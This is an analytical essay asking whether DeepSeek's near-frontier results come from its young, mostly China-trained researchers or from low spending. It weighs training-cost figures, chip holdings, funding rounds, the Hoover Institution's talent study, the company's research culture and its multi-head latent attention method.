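# Does DeepSeek's young, elite research staff explain its success better than low spending does?

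## What did DeepSeek achieve, and was it as cheap as first reported?

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that builds large language models, the kind of artificial intelligence behind chatbots and coding assistants. Liang Wenfeng, who studied artificial intelligence at Zhejiang University, founded it in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, which was then his main business. High-Flyer is a quant fund, an investment fund that trades using mathematical models run on computers. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of a July 2024 interview with Liang, ranks High-Flyer among China's top four quant funds and gives its last valuation as $8 billion.

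The company first drew wide notice in May 2024 with its V2 model. Running it cost one yuan per million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), about a seventieth of the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba all cut their prices in response. Liang said in the interview that DeepSeek had set its price a little above its costs.

V3 followed in December 2024. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company reported results comparable to those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. R1, released a month later, worked through problems step by step before answering, and US stock markets briefly fell on the news. The next generation, V4, did not arrive until April 2026 and caused much less alarm. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called it "not competitive with frontier U.S. models".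 In September 2026 DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash. It is about a third the size of the largest V4 model but scored higher on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026).

DeepSeek's gap behind the best American models varies a good deal with the test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), ran V4 Pro, the largest V4 model, through nine benchmarks and put it about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months. On one set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro solved 97%, against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished programming test that CAISI built, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI also estimates a single ability score from all the results, on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds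 of solving a given task. V4 Pro got 800 and GPT-5.5 got 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about twelve times better.

More recent measures don't settle the matter. For models that anyone can download, as DeepSeek's can be, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a closed commercial model first reached the same score. R1 was 130 days behind when it came out. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. DeepSeek's open models score no higher, so by this measure DeepSeek was at least three months behind. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, saw a smaller gap in October, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026). V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench leaderboard against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model, a difference of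 3%. But leaderboard points are hard to convert into months, and only three of the top fifteen models there were Chinese. A lag of three to eight months seems a fair estimate. That is about normal for Chinese models, which have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, according to the research group Epoch AI.

Although DeepSeek was a young company and US export controls cut it off from the best chips, it came within months of much richer rivals and mostly stayed that close. The frugality explanation for this success is that DeepSeek built near-frontier models on very little money. The talent explanation is that it succeeded mainly because of the people it recruited, most of them recent graduates of leading Chinese universities.

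The talent and low-spending explanations can overlap, because somebody had to work out how to train the model cheaply. If DeepSeek's engineers did that, then the low cost is part of what the talent explanation should explain. Low spending is a separate explanation only if DeepSeek's whole budget was small, since that would suggest that the big American labs' money had bought them little. One can check, at least roughly, whether it was small.

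### The $5.576 million training run

The case for frugality relies heavily on one cost estimate in the V3 report. DeepSeek multiplied the hours its chips spent on the final training run, the one long computation that produced the released model, by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour. The chips were Nvidia H800s, which, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, match the computing power of Nvidia's H100 but exchange data with each other more slowly. DeepSeek later did the same calculation for R1. The table rounds R1's hours to the nearest thousand.

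| Stage | Chip-hours (H800) | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final tuning of its answers | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero, R1's experimental forerunner | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: preparation of training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
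| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

The chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 are believable. Its cluster of 2,048 H800s needed 3.7 days for each trillion tokens, so training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 54 days. An outside calculation in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to estimate the work from the size of the model and its training data. It came to about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. The same calculation put the cost at only $2.9 million because it assumed a lower price per chip-hour than DeepSeek's $2, which was, if anything, high.

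The match with the formulas also means that V3 followed the usual relation between computing work and model size. DeepSeek saved by designing a model that needed less work. V3 has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), but each token passes through only 37 billion of them, about one in eighteen. DeepSeek's engineers also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and time than the longer ones then in common use, and arranged the work so that chips kept computing while exchanging data. The training run never failed badly enough for the engineers to go back to an earlier state and repeat work.

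Other teams' final training runs are of a similar size. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists 2.1 million H100-hours for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B and about 6 million hours on the newer H200 for the Swiss model Apertus-70B. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports a cost of $2.75 million for a smaller American model, at the same $2 an hour. All three models came out after V3 and have far fewer parameters, so V3 still looks efficient beside them. But several organisations, including OpenAI, could evidently complete a final run for a few million dollars.

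The $294,000 reported for R1 covers only the cost of adding reasoning to the finished V3 base model, which had already cost $5.576 million. DeepSeek made the figure public in the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* printed in September 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that 512 H800s ran for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1 itself. The $294,000 leaves out the trials that DeepSeek first ran on a smaller model with older A100 chips.

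### What the figure leaves out

DeepSeek never presented $5.576 million as the full cost of V3. The same paragraph of the V3 report excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one component of a model to see its effect.) The figure also leaves out wages and uses an assumed rent for the chips instead of their purchase price. DeepSeek tuned V3 partly on the outputs of a reasoning model from the R1 series, and the 5,000 chip-hours listed in the table for tuning can hardly cover developing that model as well.

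Experiments can add up quickly. To choose a single setting for one stage of tuning, the Olmo 3 developers ran four trials, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. That is about 37,000 chip-hours, about seven times the figure in DeepSeek's table for all of V3's final tuning.

High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100s before the US export controls, making it the only Chinese company outside the technology giants with so many. DeepSeek also had the 2,048 H800s it used for V3. At DeepSeek's own rate of $2 per GPU-hour, renting that cluster for a full year would cost about $36 million, more than six times the widely reported $5.6 million. This estimate counts only hardware that DeepSeek has disclosed.

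The larger estimates rely on guesses. In early 2025, SemiAnalysis believed that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and about 10,000 H100s, and had ordered many more H20s, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with export rules. It estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion in total and $944 million to operate. Tom's Hardware, reporting on the analysis, put the total stock at about 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes all three types.

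These numbers are uncertain. If 20,000 of the 50,000 chips were H800s and H100s, the other 30,000 or so would have to be H20s, which are much less useful for training, and some of those were perhaps still on order. High-Flyer also used the same machines for trading. A summary by the website OODA Loop gives SemiAnalysis's figure for servers as $1.3 billion instead of $1.6 billion. The 50,000 figure is widely repeated but has less independent support than that suggests, because ChinaTalk had printed it earlier as the "best guess" of Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis. DeepSeek had publicly acknowledged only the 10,000 A100s.

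Even so, the estimate would have to be far too high for DeepSeek's budget to have been small. A quarter of SemiAnalysis's figure for server spending would still be about 70 times the cost of V3's final training run.

At any plausible salary, DeepSeek's annual payroll also exceeded the $5.576 million cost of V3's training run. The company had about 150 staff at the time, so a payroll of that size would mean average pay of about $37,000, which would be low for an AI researcher at a large Chinese technology company. If all 150 earned $200,000, the payroll would be $30 million, more than five times the cost of the run. That salary is an assumption, and the total is best read as a rough upper bound, since junior staff earn less and not everyone spent a full year on V3.

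### The money since then

In the 2024 interview, Liang said that DeepSeek had no plans to raise funds in the short term. "Money has never been the problem for us", he said; the problem was the ban on advanced chips. But DeepSeek pitched to investors in May 2026 and closed a funding round in June, raising more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), according to *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026). The deal valued DeepSeek at more than $50 billion and made it China's most valuable AI startup.

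Liang provided about 40% of the money. The other main backers were the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to Dina's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly reopens talks on a RMB50 billion second funding round* (2026) reported that by August DeepSeek was in talks about a second round of the same size, at a valuation of about 500 billion yuan.

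None of this money paid for V3 or R1, so it isn't evidence that those models were expensive. But DeepSeek is no longer a low-budget laboratory, since the first round alone was worth about 1,300 times the cost of V3's final training run.

It is still fair to call DeepSeek frugal with its chips. In 2024 Liang estimated that the best Chinese labs needed about four times as much computing power as the world's leaders to get the same result. He attributed half of the problem to model design and training methods and half to the use of data, and said DeepSeek was trying to close those gaps. The V3 run suggests that it largely did. The advantage has lasted, at least for customers. CAISI compared the cost of running V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53% less to 41% more.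 V4.1 Flash then launched at $0.60 per million output tokens in off-peak hours, as Franzen (2026) reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, compared with $3.48 for V4 Pro in April. Prices may not reflect costs, since a company with billions in the bank can afford to sell at a loss. But together with the chip-hours, they make a reasonable case that DeepSeek gets unusually good results from each chip. It had a hedge fund's fortune and thousands of chips behind it, though, so it did not build a near-frontier model for only $6 million.

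## Whom does DeepSeek hire, and how young and elite are they?

The picture of DeepSeek's staff as young, elite and trained in China comes largely from Liang. In the July 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated, he said the people behind V2 were mostly fresh graduates of top universities, doctoral students in their fourth or fifth year, and others who had graduated a few years earlier. He said none of them were Chinese researchers who had come back after studying or working abroad. The top fifty experts might not be in China, he said, but perhaps DeepSeek could train such people itself. He looked for passion and curiosity in applicants, and thought young people more often had the confidence to try something new.

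Wired, the Financial Times, the South China Morning Post and Rest of World similarly reported that many recruits came from Tsinghua University and Peking University, the two most prestigious in China. A headhunter told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr that DeepSeek would almost certainly reject anyone with more than eight years' experience. That is more specific than anything Liang said, but it is one recruiter's impression. Liang also had a reason to describe his staff this way, because he was competing with much larger companies for graduates, and a reputation for giving newcomers the important work would help him recruit them.

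DeepSeek publishes no staff list, but its papers credit a long list of contributors by name, so outsiders can look them up.

### The Hoover study

The largest study of DeepSeek's researchers is *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025). Amy Zegart is a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, where Emerson Johnston was a master's student. They collected the names of 223 people credited on five DeepSeek papers, from the one on its first language model in January 2024 to the one on R1 a year later. They then looked up each name in OpenAlex, a free research catalogue with a profile of each author's publications, citations and institutions. They analysed 211 profiles, of which 201 listed at least one institution.

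Of those 201 people, 111 (55%) had only ever belonged to Chinese institutions. Only four had never belonged to a Chinese institution. Forty-nine had a tie to a US institution, 31 of them for a single year. Nineteen of the 49 had started in China, gone abroad and come back. Seven had gone from China to the United States and stayed. Zegart and Johnston concluded that China can now produce first-rate AI researchers almost entirely by itself.

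They also thought the press had understated these researchers' experience. For comparison, they used the 265 people listed as authors on OpenAI's system card (a safety and performance report) for o1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek designed R1 to match.

| Group | People | Median publications | Median citations | Mean citations | Median h-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All DeepSeek authors | 211 | 24 | 249 | 1,059 | 7 |
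| Key Team | 31 | 51 | 501 | 1,554 | 10 |
| OpenAI o1 authors | 265 | 16 | 338 | 4,403 | 6 |

Zegart and Johnston wrote that DeepSeek's talent was "not so green after all". The median member of their "Key Team", the 31 people credited on all five DeepSeek papers they studied, had about one and a half times as many citations as the median OpenAI author. OpenAI's mean is far higher, mostly because of a few very famous researchers.

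### What the citations measure

The Key Team is a selected group of people who stayed from the first paper to the last, nearly all of whom worked purely in research and engineering. Zegart and Johnston compared them with everyone on the o1 card, but a fairer comparison would have been with OpenAI staff who appear on several of that company's papers in a row. Across all authors at each company, DeepSeek's median citation count is lower than OpenAI's (249 against 338), though its median h-index is slightly higher.

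Even that comparison is rough. The V3 report lists 197 authors, about a quarter of whom labelled data or worked in business and compliance. Few of them are likely to have published much, so they probably pull DeepSeek's median down. OpenAI's list may include similar staff. The comparison shows at most that the two groups were in the same range.

The citation counts also include some citations of the DeepSeek papers themselves. Zegart and Johnston took their data from OpenAlex in February 2025, when V2 had been out for nine months. Key Team members by definition contributed to all five papers, which accounts for some of their lead over their colleagues. An update by the same two researchers, published by the Hoover Institution in June 2026, suggests how large this effect can be. It added the papers on V3.2 and V4, which brought the pool to 356 authors. The median number of citations rose from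 249 to 681, even though the pool had taken in more than 130 new people, and added experience can't explain so fast a rise. Zegart and Johnston attribute it partly to how quickly other researchers took up DeepSeek's 2025 work.

Citations don't measure age. A doctoral student in machine learning can be well cited before starting a first job. A 28-year-old who has just finished a doctorate and has ten well-cited papers would match the Key Team's median h-index and still fit Liang's description of a fresh graduate. So the Hoover figures are evidence that DeepSeek's researchers weren't "untested", a word Zegart and Johnston took from the press coverage, but hardly evidence that the researchers weren't young.

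A paper's author list can also include people who aren't on staff. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Unicorn DeepSeek Is on the Hunt for 150 Engineers*, Liang put the team at 160 people in early 2025, just after the V3 report credited 197. A person close to the company told the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) that more than half of the staff worked on algorithms and that the total had never passed 200 before the summer of 2026. If so, at least 150 of the 356 authors in the update must have been interns, people who had since left or others outside the regular staff. The Hoover figures cover everyone who contributed over more than two years, some perhaps for only a few months.

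### Mistaken identities

OpenAlex has to match publications to people. This is hard for Chinese names because many different names are spelled the same in Latin letters. When the database merges two people, the resulting profile combines their careers and citations.

Such mix-ups seem to have happened often. The US institutions in the DeepSeek authors' profiles include Boston Children's Hospital, the MD Anderson Cancer Center, the drug makers Pfizer and Amgen, the Electric Power Research Institute and FuelCell Energy. The 49 people with US ties were linked to 65 American institutions, and no institution was linked to more than three of them. Random mix-ups would also produce this spread, which Zegart and Johnston took as a sign of broad exposure to American research.

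The sources conflict most clearly on Liang himself. Zegart and Johnston count him among the researchers who moved repeatedly between China and the United States. According to the introduction to the interview in ChinaTalk, he had no overseas background, unlike other quant fund founders.

Readers can check several other profiles against the College Towns blog post *Where Did the DeepSeek Team Go to University?*, whose author traced DeepSeek's main contributors by hand through their personal sites and professional profiles. Zegart and Johnston count eight Key Team members with US ties, and their paper names eight people who fit. College Towns lists degrees for six of the eight, including Liang, and all of those degrees are from Chinese universities.

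| Key Team member | Foreign ties according to Zegart and Johnston | Education according to College Towns |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | Repeated moves between China and the US | Zhejiang University, bachelor's and master's |
| Zhenda Xie | Eight years at UCLA and Optica | University of Science and Technology of China; doctorate at Tsinghua |
| Daya Guo | Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute; Microsoft Research in the UK | Sun Yat-sen University, including a doctorate run jointly with Microsoft Research Asia |
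| Peiyi Wang | Boston College | Tianjin University; doctorate at Peking |
| Qihao Zhu | Carnegie Mellon; an institution in Singapore | Doctorate at Peking |
| Zhihong Shao | University of Michigan | Beihang University; doctorate at Tsinghua |

A visit abroad could explain some of these differences. Another contributor to R1 was a visiting doctoral student at Stanford, and a visit would not show up as a degree. A visit is less likely to explain Xie's case, since Optica is a scientific society for optics. Zegart and Johnston also count Wang among those who moved to the United States and stayed, yet DeepSeek named Wang as a core contributor to R1. At least some of these profiles very probably include parts of other people's careers.

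The 2026 update gives another reason for doubt. It again lists 31 people in the Key Team, now credited on all seven papers. They must also be on the first five, so they should be the same 31 people. In 2025, 14 of the 28 members with known institutions had spent their whole careers in China. In 2026, only ten of the 31 had. Either at least four team members took a post abroad within about a year, or OpenAlex changed its records of their past. The update also gives the team's earlier median as roughly 700 citations, while the first study gives 501.

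Merged profiles make people look more international and better published than they are. DeepSeek's staff was therefore probably more often trained in China than the Hoover figures suggest, which strengthens Zegart and Johnston's main conclusion. It was probably also less experienced, which weakens their claim that the staff was experienced. A median of 24 publications is hard to believe for a group in which a quarter were annotators and business staff and, if Liang was right, most of the rest were recent graduates. OpenAlex can also split one person's work between two profiles, which would lower the counts, but the odd cases here all point to merging.

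The youngest people are also the most likely to be missing from the data. Ten of the 211 authors in the first study had no known institution. They averaged 4.4 publications and 8.6 citations, and Zegart and Johnston thought they were probably junior. By 2026, 85 of 356 authors, or 24%, had no known institution. The update found that 53.5% of the other 271 had worked or studied only in China. If most of the 85 were also beginners, and beginners at DeepSeek mostly come straight from Chinese universities, the real share with experience only in China is higher than 53.5%.

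The evidence supports Liang's statement about returnees fairly well. R1 had 18 core contributors, and College Towns could trace the education of 12. None of the 12 had a degree from outside China, though one had a doctorate from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. DeepSeek-VL2, a model that handles images as well as text, had two authors with foreign doctorates, one from Monash University in Australia and the other from the University of Texas at Austin. This doesn't contradict Liang, who had spoken only of V2, but it shows that the company did hire some returnees.

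Researchers who stayed in China could still have ties to American companies. Guo's doctoral programme involved Microsoft Research Asia, Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, and Xie was an intern there. Some of the contributors' advisers also worked there. Most of the advisers College Towns identified, at the universities and at Microsoft, had trained mainly in China.

### Tsinghua and Peking

The Hoover study offers only modest support for the idea that DeepSeek recruits mainly from the two most famous universities. Of the 211 authors, Zegart and Johnston found 20 with a direct affiliation to Peking University and 16 with one to Tsinghua, at most 17% in total. Sun Yat-sen University and Nanjing University had ten each. The largest group, 53 people, had ties to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research organisation, or to one of its 153 affiliated institutions, although only 18 were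 directly at the academy. Zegart and Johnston regard the academy as the centre of the network that trained DeepSeek's researchers. Its count may also include some people by mistake, because the academy has produced more than 840,000 publications and a researcher with a common name has a good chance of sharing it with someone there.

The university figures are probably too low. A catalogue like OpenAlex records people's affiliations mostly from the addresses printed on their publications, so it has no record of the university of a student who earned a bachelor's or master's degree without publishing. If that student's first paper is a DeepSeek paper, the catalogue may list them only as DeepSeek staff. A company that hires people straight from their degrees will have many such cases.

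The share who studied at Peking University or Tsinghua is much higher among the leading researchers. College Towns could trace 12 of R1's 18 core contributors, and found that four had studied at Peking and two at Tsinghua. That is at least a third of all 18, and would be two thirds if the six untraced contributors had also studied at either university. Of the six known to have studied there, only one is listed with a first degree from either. Four came as graduate students after studying at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Tianjin University, Beihang University and the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. Another core contributor began at the Heilongjiang Institute of Engineering, a provincial college, and went on to a doctorate at Wuhan University.

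"Elite" is a fair word for the people who led the work on R1, if it covers a dozen or so strong Chinese universities rather than only two. It fits the full list of authors less well. The evidence for "young" is thinner. Five of the 12 have a master's as their highest listed degree, which fits a team of recent graduates, but College Towns gives no graduation dates. The remaining evidence is Liang's description and the headhunter's, which agree with each other. The Hoover figures don't contradict them if citations aren't treated as a measure of age.

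### The hiring drive of 2026

Since the summer of 2026, DeepSeek has been recruiting a wider range of people. On 25 June it announced that it wanted to at least double the size of every department. Xu (2026) reported in *DeepSeek on hiring spree* that it advertised 33 kinds of position. In keeping with its old philosophy, DeepSeek said that it had "never sought geniuses" and that it gave newcomers the most important tasks directly. According to 凤凰网, all the positions were open to interns.

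But many of the jobs had little to do with the research DeepSeek was known for. The company wanted product managers for medical and legal data and for languages other than English. It also wanted people to build a data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026).

The change was clearer in September, when Cui Tianyi advertised about 150 openings, nearly as many people as the whole company had in early 2025. Cui had joined in March to lead a new team that turns DeepSeek's models into agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves). He was looking mainly for engineers with two to ten years' experience, so some of them would have failed the test that the headhunter described to 36Kr. According to Yicai Global, he said that the amount of data, the number of users and the volume of training work were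 all growing quickly, and that DeepSeek's existing systems might not cope. Engineers who have already run large systems can help with that.

DeepSeek still appears open to young recruits. According to Yicai's Chinese-language report, Cui also invited new graduates and people with less than two years' experience to apply, and said he would relax the experience requirement for exceptional candidates. Tao (2026) notes in *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications* that none of the 150 posts was in AI research, so DeepSeek may well go on choosing its researchers as before while it hires experienced engineers to support them. TechNode reported that the company was still expanding rapidly in late October. Anyone hired in this drive came too late to work on V3, R1 or the first V4 models, so the new hiring policy does not help explain how DeepSeek first caught up.

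## Is it the people, or the way they are organised and equipped?

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent can hire from the same Chinese universities as DeepSeek, and they are much richer. If DeepSeek's recruits have achieved more than theirs, the cause may be the way DeepSeek runs its research, or the chips it gives its staff, rather than anything special about the recruits.

### How DeepSeek works

DeepSeek has few layers of management, and its researchers largely choose their own work. In the 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated, Liang said the company had no separate departments and generally didn't fix people's roles in advance. Anyone with an idea could use the training chips at any time without approval and team up with any interested colleague. Once an idea showed promise, DeepSeek's leadership assigned people and chips to it.

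According to a leaked transcript that Liang has not confirmed is genuine, he told investors on a call in May 2026 that assigned work should take up no more than half of an employee's time and that people could do whatever they wanted with the rest (Royle, 2026, *Despite China’s 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don’t*). Employees have no performance targets and seldom work overtime. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* adds that staff can pursue their own projects as long as computing power is available, a condition Liang had left out in 2024.

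Most of this comes from Liang himself, but other accounts agree with it. KrASIA, drawing on interviews by 36Kr, describes a flat hierarchy in which staff choose topics and allocate resources together. According to LabIndex's *DeepSeek Before V4* (2026), an unsigned summary of a press article, most employees go home between 6 and 7 p.m. Liang believes that nobody does good work for more than six to eight hours a day, and that tired people make decisions that waste chip time.

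This is unusual in China, where many technology companies expect staff to work from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, a schedule known as 996. In *DeepSeek's Secret to Success*, Tan, a doctoral student at MIT, writes that the typical large company ranks employees against each other, demands weekly or even daily reports and sometimes sets rival teams the same task. DeepSeek does none of these things, and Tan thinks the autonomy it gives young researchers let them overtake better-funded competitors. But the short hours can't be essential, because engineers at Google and OpenAI work 70 to 80 hours a week, according to LabIndex, and their models are ahead of DeepSeek's.

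Calling DeepSeek "flat" also understates how much depends on Liang. LabIndex describes three main groups, for model architecture, infrastructure and data, each with a few dozen people and loose boundaries. The research staff has only two levels, Liang and everyone else. He has no deputy and attends every team's meetings, so he presumably has a large say in which ideas get resources. The researchers' freedom is also limited by the need for work that few would choose out of curiosity, such as data labelling. Liang told the investors that about half of the core researchers were doing it, according to a partial translation of the call in The Low Down, Momentum Works' newsletter. He said DeepSeek could not afford to label as much high-quality data as American labs did.

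### What came from the hedge fund

Some of these habits are older than DeepSeek. The 2024 interviewer recalled that High-Flyer had rarely set goals or tasks from above, and Liang replied that DeepSeek was "still entirely bottom-up". The technical habits are probably just as important. Kevin Xu, an investor who used to work at GitHub, told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that High-Flyer had probably run its own data centre since about 2019. Quant funds adapt their software closely to their hardware to trade faster. DeepSeek's engineers did the same for language models, and wrote some of their code at a lower level than CUDA, the system that most programmers use for Nvidia's chips.

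High-Flyer's money also meant that DeepSeek didn't have to sell anything. Kevin Xu contrasted DeepSeek with Moonshot, which answers to outside investors, and with the laboratories at Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which have to meet internal commercial goals. Such companies hire well-known researchers partly to reassure the people who fund them. DeepSeek didn't need to do this, and it could let an unknown graduate test a hunch at once instead of waiting two weeks for chips. Tan similarly contrasts DeepSeek with Zhipu, a state-backed start-up that recruited industry veterans.

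Tan and Kevin Xu both accept a comparison with OpenAI before ChatGPT. OpenAI had about 150 people in 2019, roughly as many as DeepSeek had when it released R1. OpenAI had an unusual corporate structure and no clear idea how it would make money. It also relied on young staff, partly because experienced researchers did not want to join a company trying to build human-level AI.

DeepSeek did not entirely choose to be independent of outside investors. According to LabIndex, Liang met investors in 2023 and offered them capped returns, similar to the terms OpenAI had given Microsoft, but none invested. A hedge fund's support was not enough by itself either. Caixin Global (2025) reported that other Chinese quant funds, including Ubiquant, were also working on language models and hiring for them. Ubiquant's researchers had by then co-written a paper on reproducing DeepSeek's work.

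DeepSeek was freer from commercial pressure when it developed V3 and R1 than it is now. When asked in the 2026 call whether DeepSeek resembled Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, Liang said it didn't, because DeepSeek had to earn money.

### One idea, from a researcher to a product

Multi-head latent attention (MLA) is DeepSeek's method for compressing what a model must keep in memory about earlier text. Introduced in V2, it is the best-documented example of how an idea moves through the company. Liang said in 2024 that a young researcher reviewed the main trends in attention, the part of a model that relates each token to the ones before it, and then thought of designing an alternative. DeepSeek formed a team, which took months to make the idea work. Another AI researcher told the interviewer that most companies would have rejected the idea at the start, because hardly anyone had successfully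 changed attention in a large model.

Attention consists of many similar calculations, called heads, that run side by side. V3 has 128 of them in each layer. For every earlier token, each head needs two lists of numbers, called a key and a value. It compares the key with the current token and passes on the value in proportion to how well the key matches. Recomputing the keys and values for each new token would take too long, so models store them. The store grows with the text, and reading it from memory becomes the main thing that slows the model down.

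MLA shrinks the store in the following way, as Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025) explain in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*:

1. The model multiplies its internal representation of a token (7,168 numbers in V3) by a matrix that it learned in training. The result is a single vector, c, of 512 numbers, and the model stores this instead of the keys and values.
2. Other learned matrices can turn c back into a key and a value for each head. If one of these matrices is U, that head's key is Uc.
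3. The model never has to carry out this expansion. To compare the current token's query, q, with the key, it needs q · (Uc), which equals (Uᵀq) · c. So it can transform the query once and compare it directly with all the stored vectors. A similar shortcut works for the values.
4. Word order needs separate treatment. V2 and V3 record a token's position by rotating its key, and a different rotation for every position would break the shortcut in step 3. DeepSeek therefore put the position into an extra key of 64 numbers that all the heads share.

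As in V2, V3's compressed vector is four times as long as one head's key, and its position key is half as long as a head's key. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, V3 has 128 heads, with 128 numbers in each key and value, so ordinary attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. MLA stores 512 for the compressed vector and 64 for the position key, a total of 576, or 1.8% as many. Over V3's 61 layers, at two bytes per number, MLA takes up about 70 kilobytes per token instead of 4 megabytes. A text of 100,000 tokens would take up 7 gigabytes instead of 400.

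The advantage over real competitors was smaller, because they already saved memory more simply, by letting several heads share the same keys and values. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, by DeepSeek's engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), reports that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B stores 328 kilobytes per token and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B stores 516. V3 needs between a fifth and a seventh as much. The introduction to the 2024 interview says that MLA cuts memory to between 5% and 13% of the ordinary amount. A model with V2's proportions would need about 17 to 45 heads to match those figures, so the figures may come from smaller test models.

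DeepSeek also reported that MLA performed better than ordinary attention. Wang and Kantarcioglu find this surprising, since compression should lose information. They suspect that the separate position key is responsible, but DeepSeek had not published a test of that part alone. The team evidently didn't know from theory that MLA would work so well and had to train models to find out.

MLA needed a talented person to think of it, but the idea might have gone no further at a company where researchers had to justify every use of the chips. Only a company with a lot of chips could have built it into V2, which has 236 billion parameters. Since MLA would probably not exist without the talent, the freedom to use the chips and the chips themselves, it makes little sense to ask what share of the credit each deserves. This success story also comes from Liang, the head of the company, who did not say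 how many other ideas had used up months of work and failed.

DeepSeek published the method, and others adopted it. Moonshot's Kimi-K3 uses the same arrangement of a compressed vector and a separate key, though without the position rotation, according to *NVFP4-MLA* (2026). Liang had already said in 2024 that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team and culture, because others could eventually copy any single technique.

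### What Liang told investors

The investor call lasted about four hours, and a Chinese transcript began to circulate in late July. The Low Down and ChinaTalk both say the audience was investors, which fits the questions about returns and stock markets better than Royle's description of a discussion with staff. The transcript is probably authentic. ChinaTalk says Liang was reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused a new funding round, and he would be unlikely to do that over a forgery.

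He called his staff "a bunch of very ordinary people", according to Royle, and ChinaTalk says he put DeepSeek's results down to teamwork. He compared exploratory research to a lucky dip that anyone can try, and he couldn't say whether someone who pulled out something good owed it to talent or to something else. He also didn't expect talent to remain a bottleneck. He said that shortages of web developers and pilots had passed quickly once people trained for the jobs, and that the shortage of AI specialists was already easing. He said American labs were ahead in the final stages of training because they had started earlier and had more capital and more chips.

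This account is convenient for someone raising money. Investors can pay for chips but can't make researchers cleverer, and they might be nervous about a company that depended on a few stars whom Tencent could hire away. Liang also discourages praise of individual researchers, so he would probably play down their abilities anyway.

However, he had said something similar in 2024, when he wasn't looking for money. He argued then that Chinese companies had enough capital to innovate but lacked confidence and didn't know how to organise a high concentration of talented people. He also told the investors that DeepSeek already had enough money to expand its data work as fast as was practical, which was unlikely to help him raise more. His belief in organisation is probably sincere. But he designed the organisation, so he isn't a neutral judge of how much it contributed, and his 2024 remark assumed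 the talented people were already there.

### Chips, scarcity and copying

Chips and patient money are the simplest explanation of why DeepSeek did better than other Chinese start-ups. According to the 2024 interview, DeepSeek was one of seven start-ups building large models. Thanks to High-Flyer, it had more A100s than any of the others, and it was the only one that had not raised outside capital or built consumer products. However, its advantage in chips has not proved decisive in the long run. Moonshot, which took investors' money, had the leading open-weight model by December 2026.

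Chips can't explain why DeepSeek did better than much larger companies. The V3 technical report compared V3 with the best open models from Alibaba and Meta, using the version of each model before final tuning. The table combines some of those results with measurements by Zhao and colleagues.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 72 billion | 405 billion |
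| Training work per token (billions of operations) | 250 | 394 | 2,448 |
| Score on MATH (mathematics) | 61.6% | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| Score on HumanEval (programming) | 65.2% | 53.0% | 54.9% |

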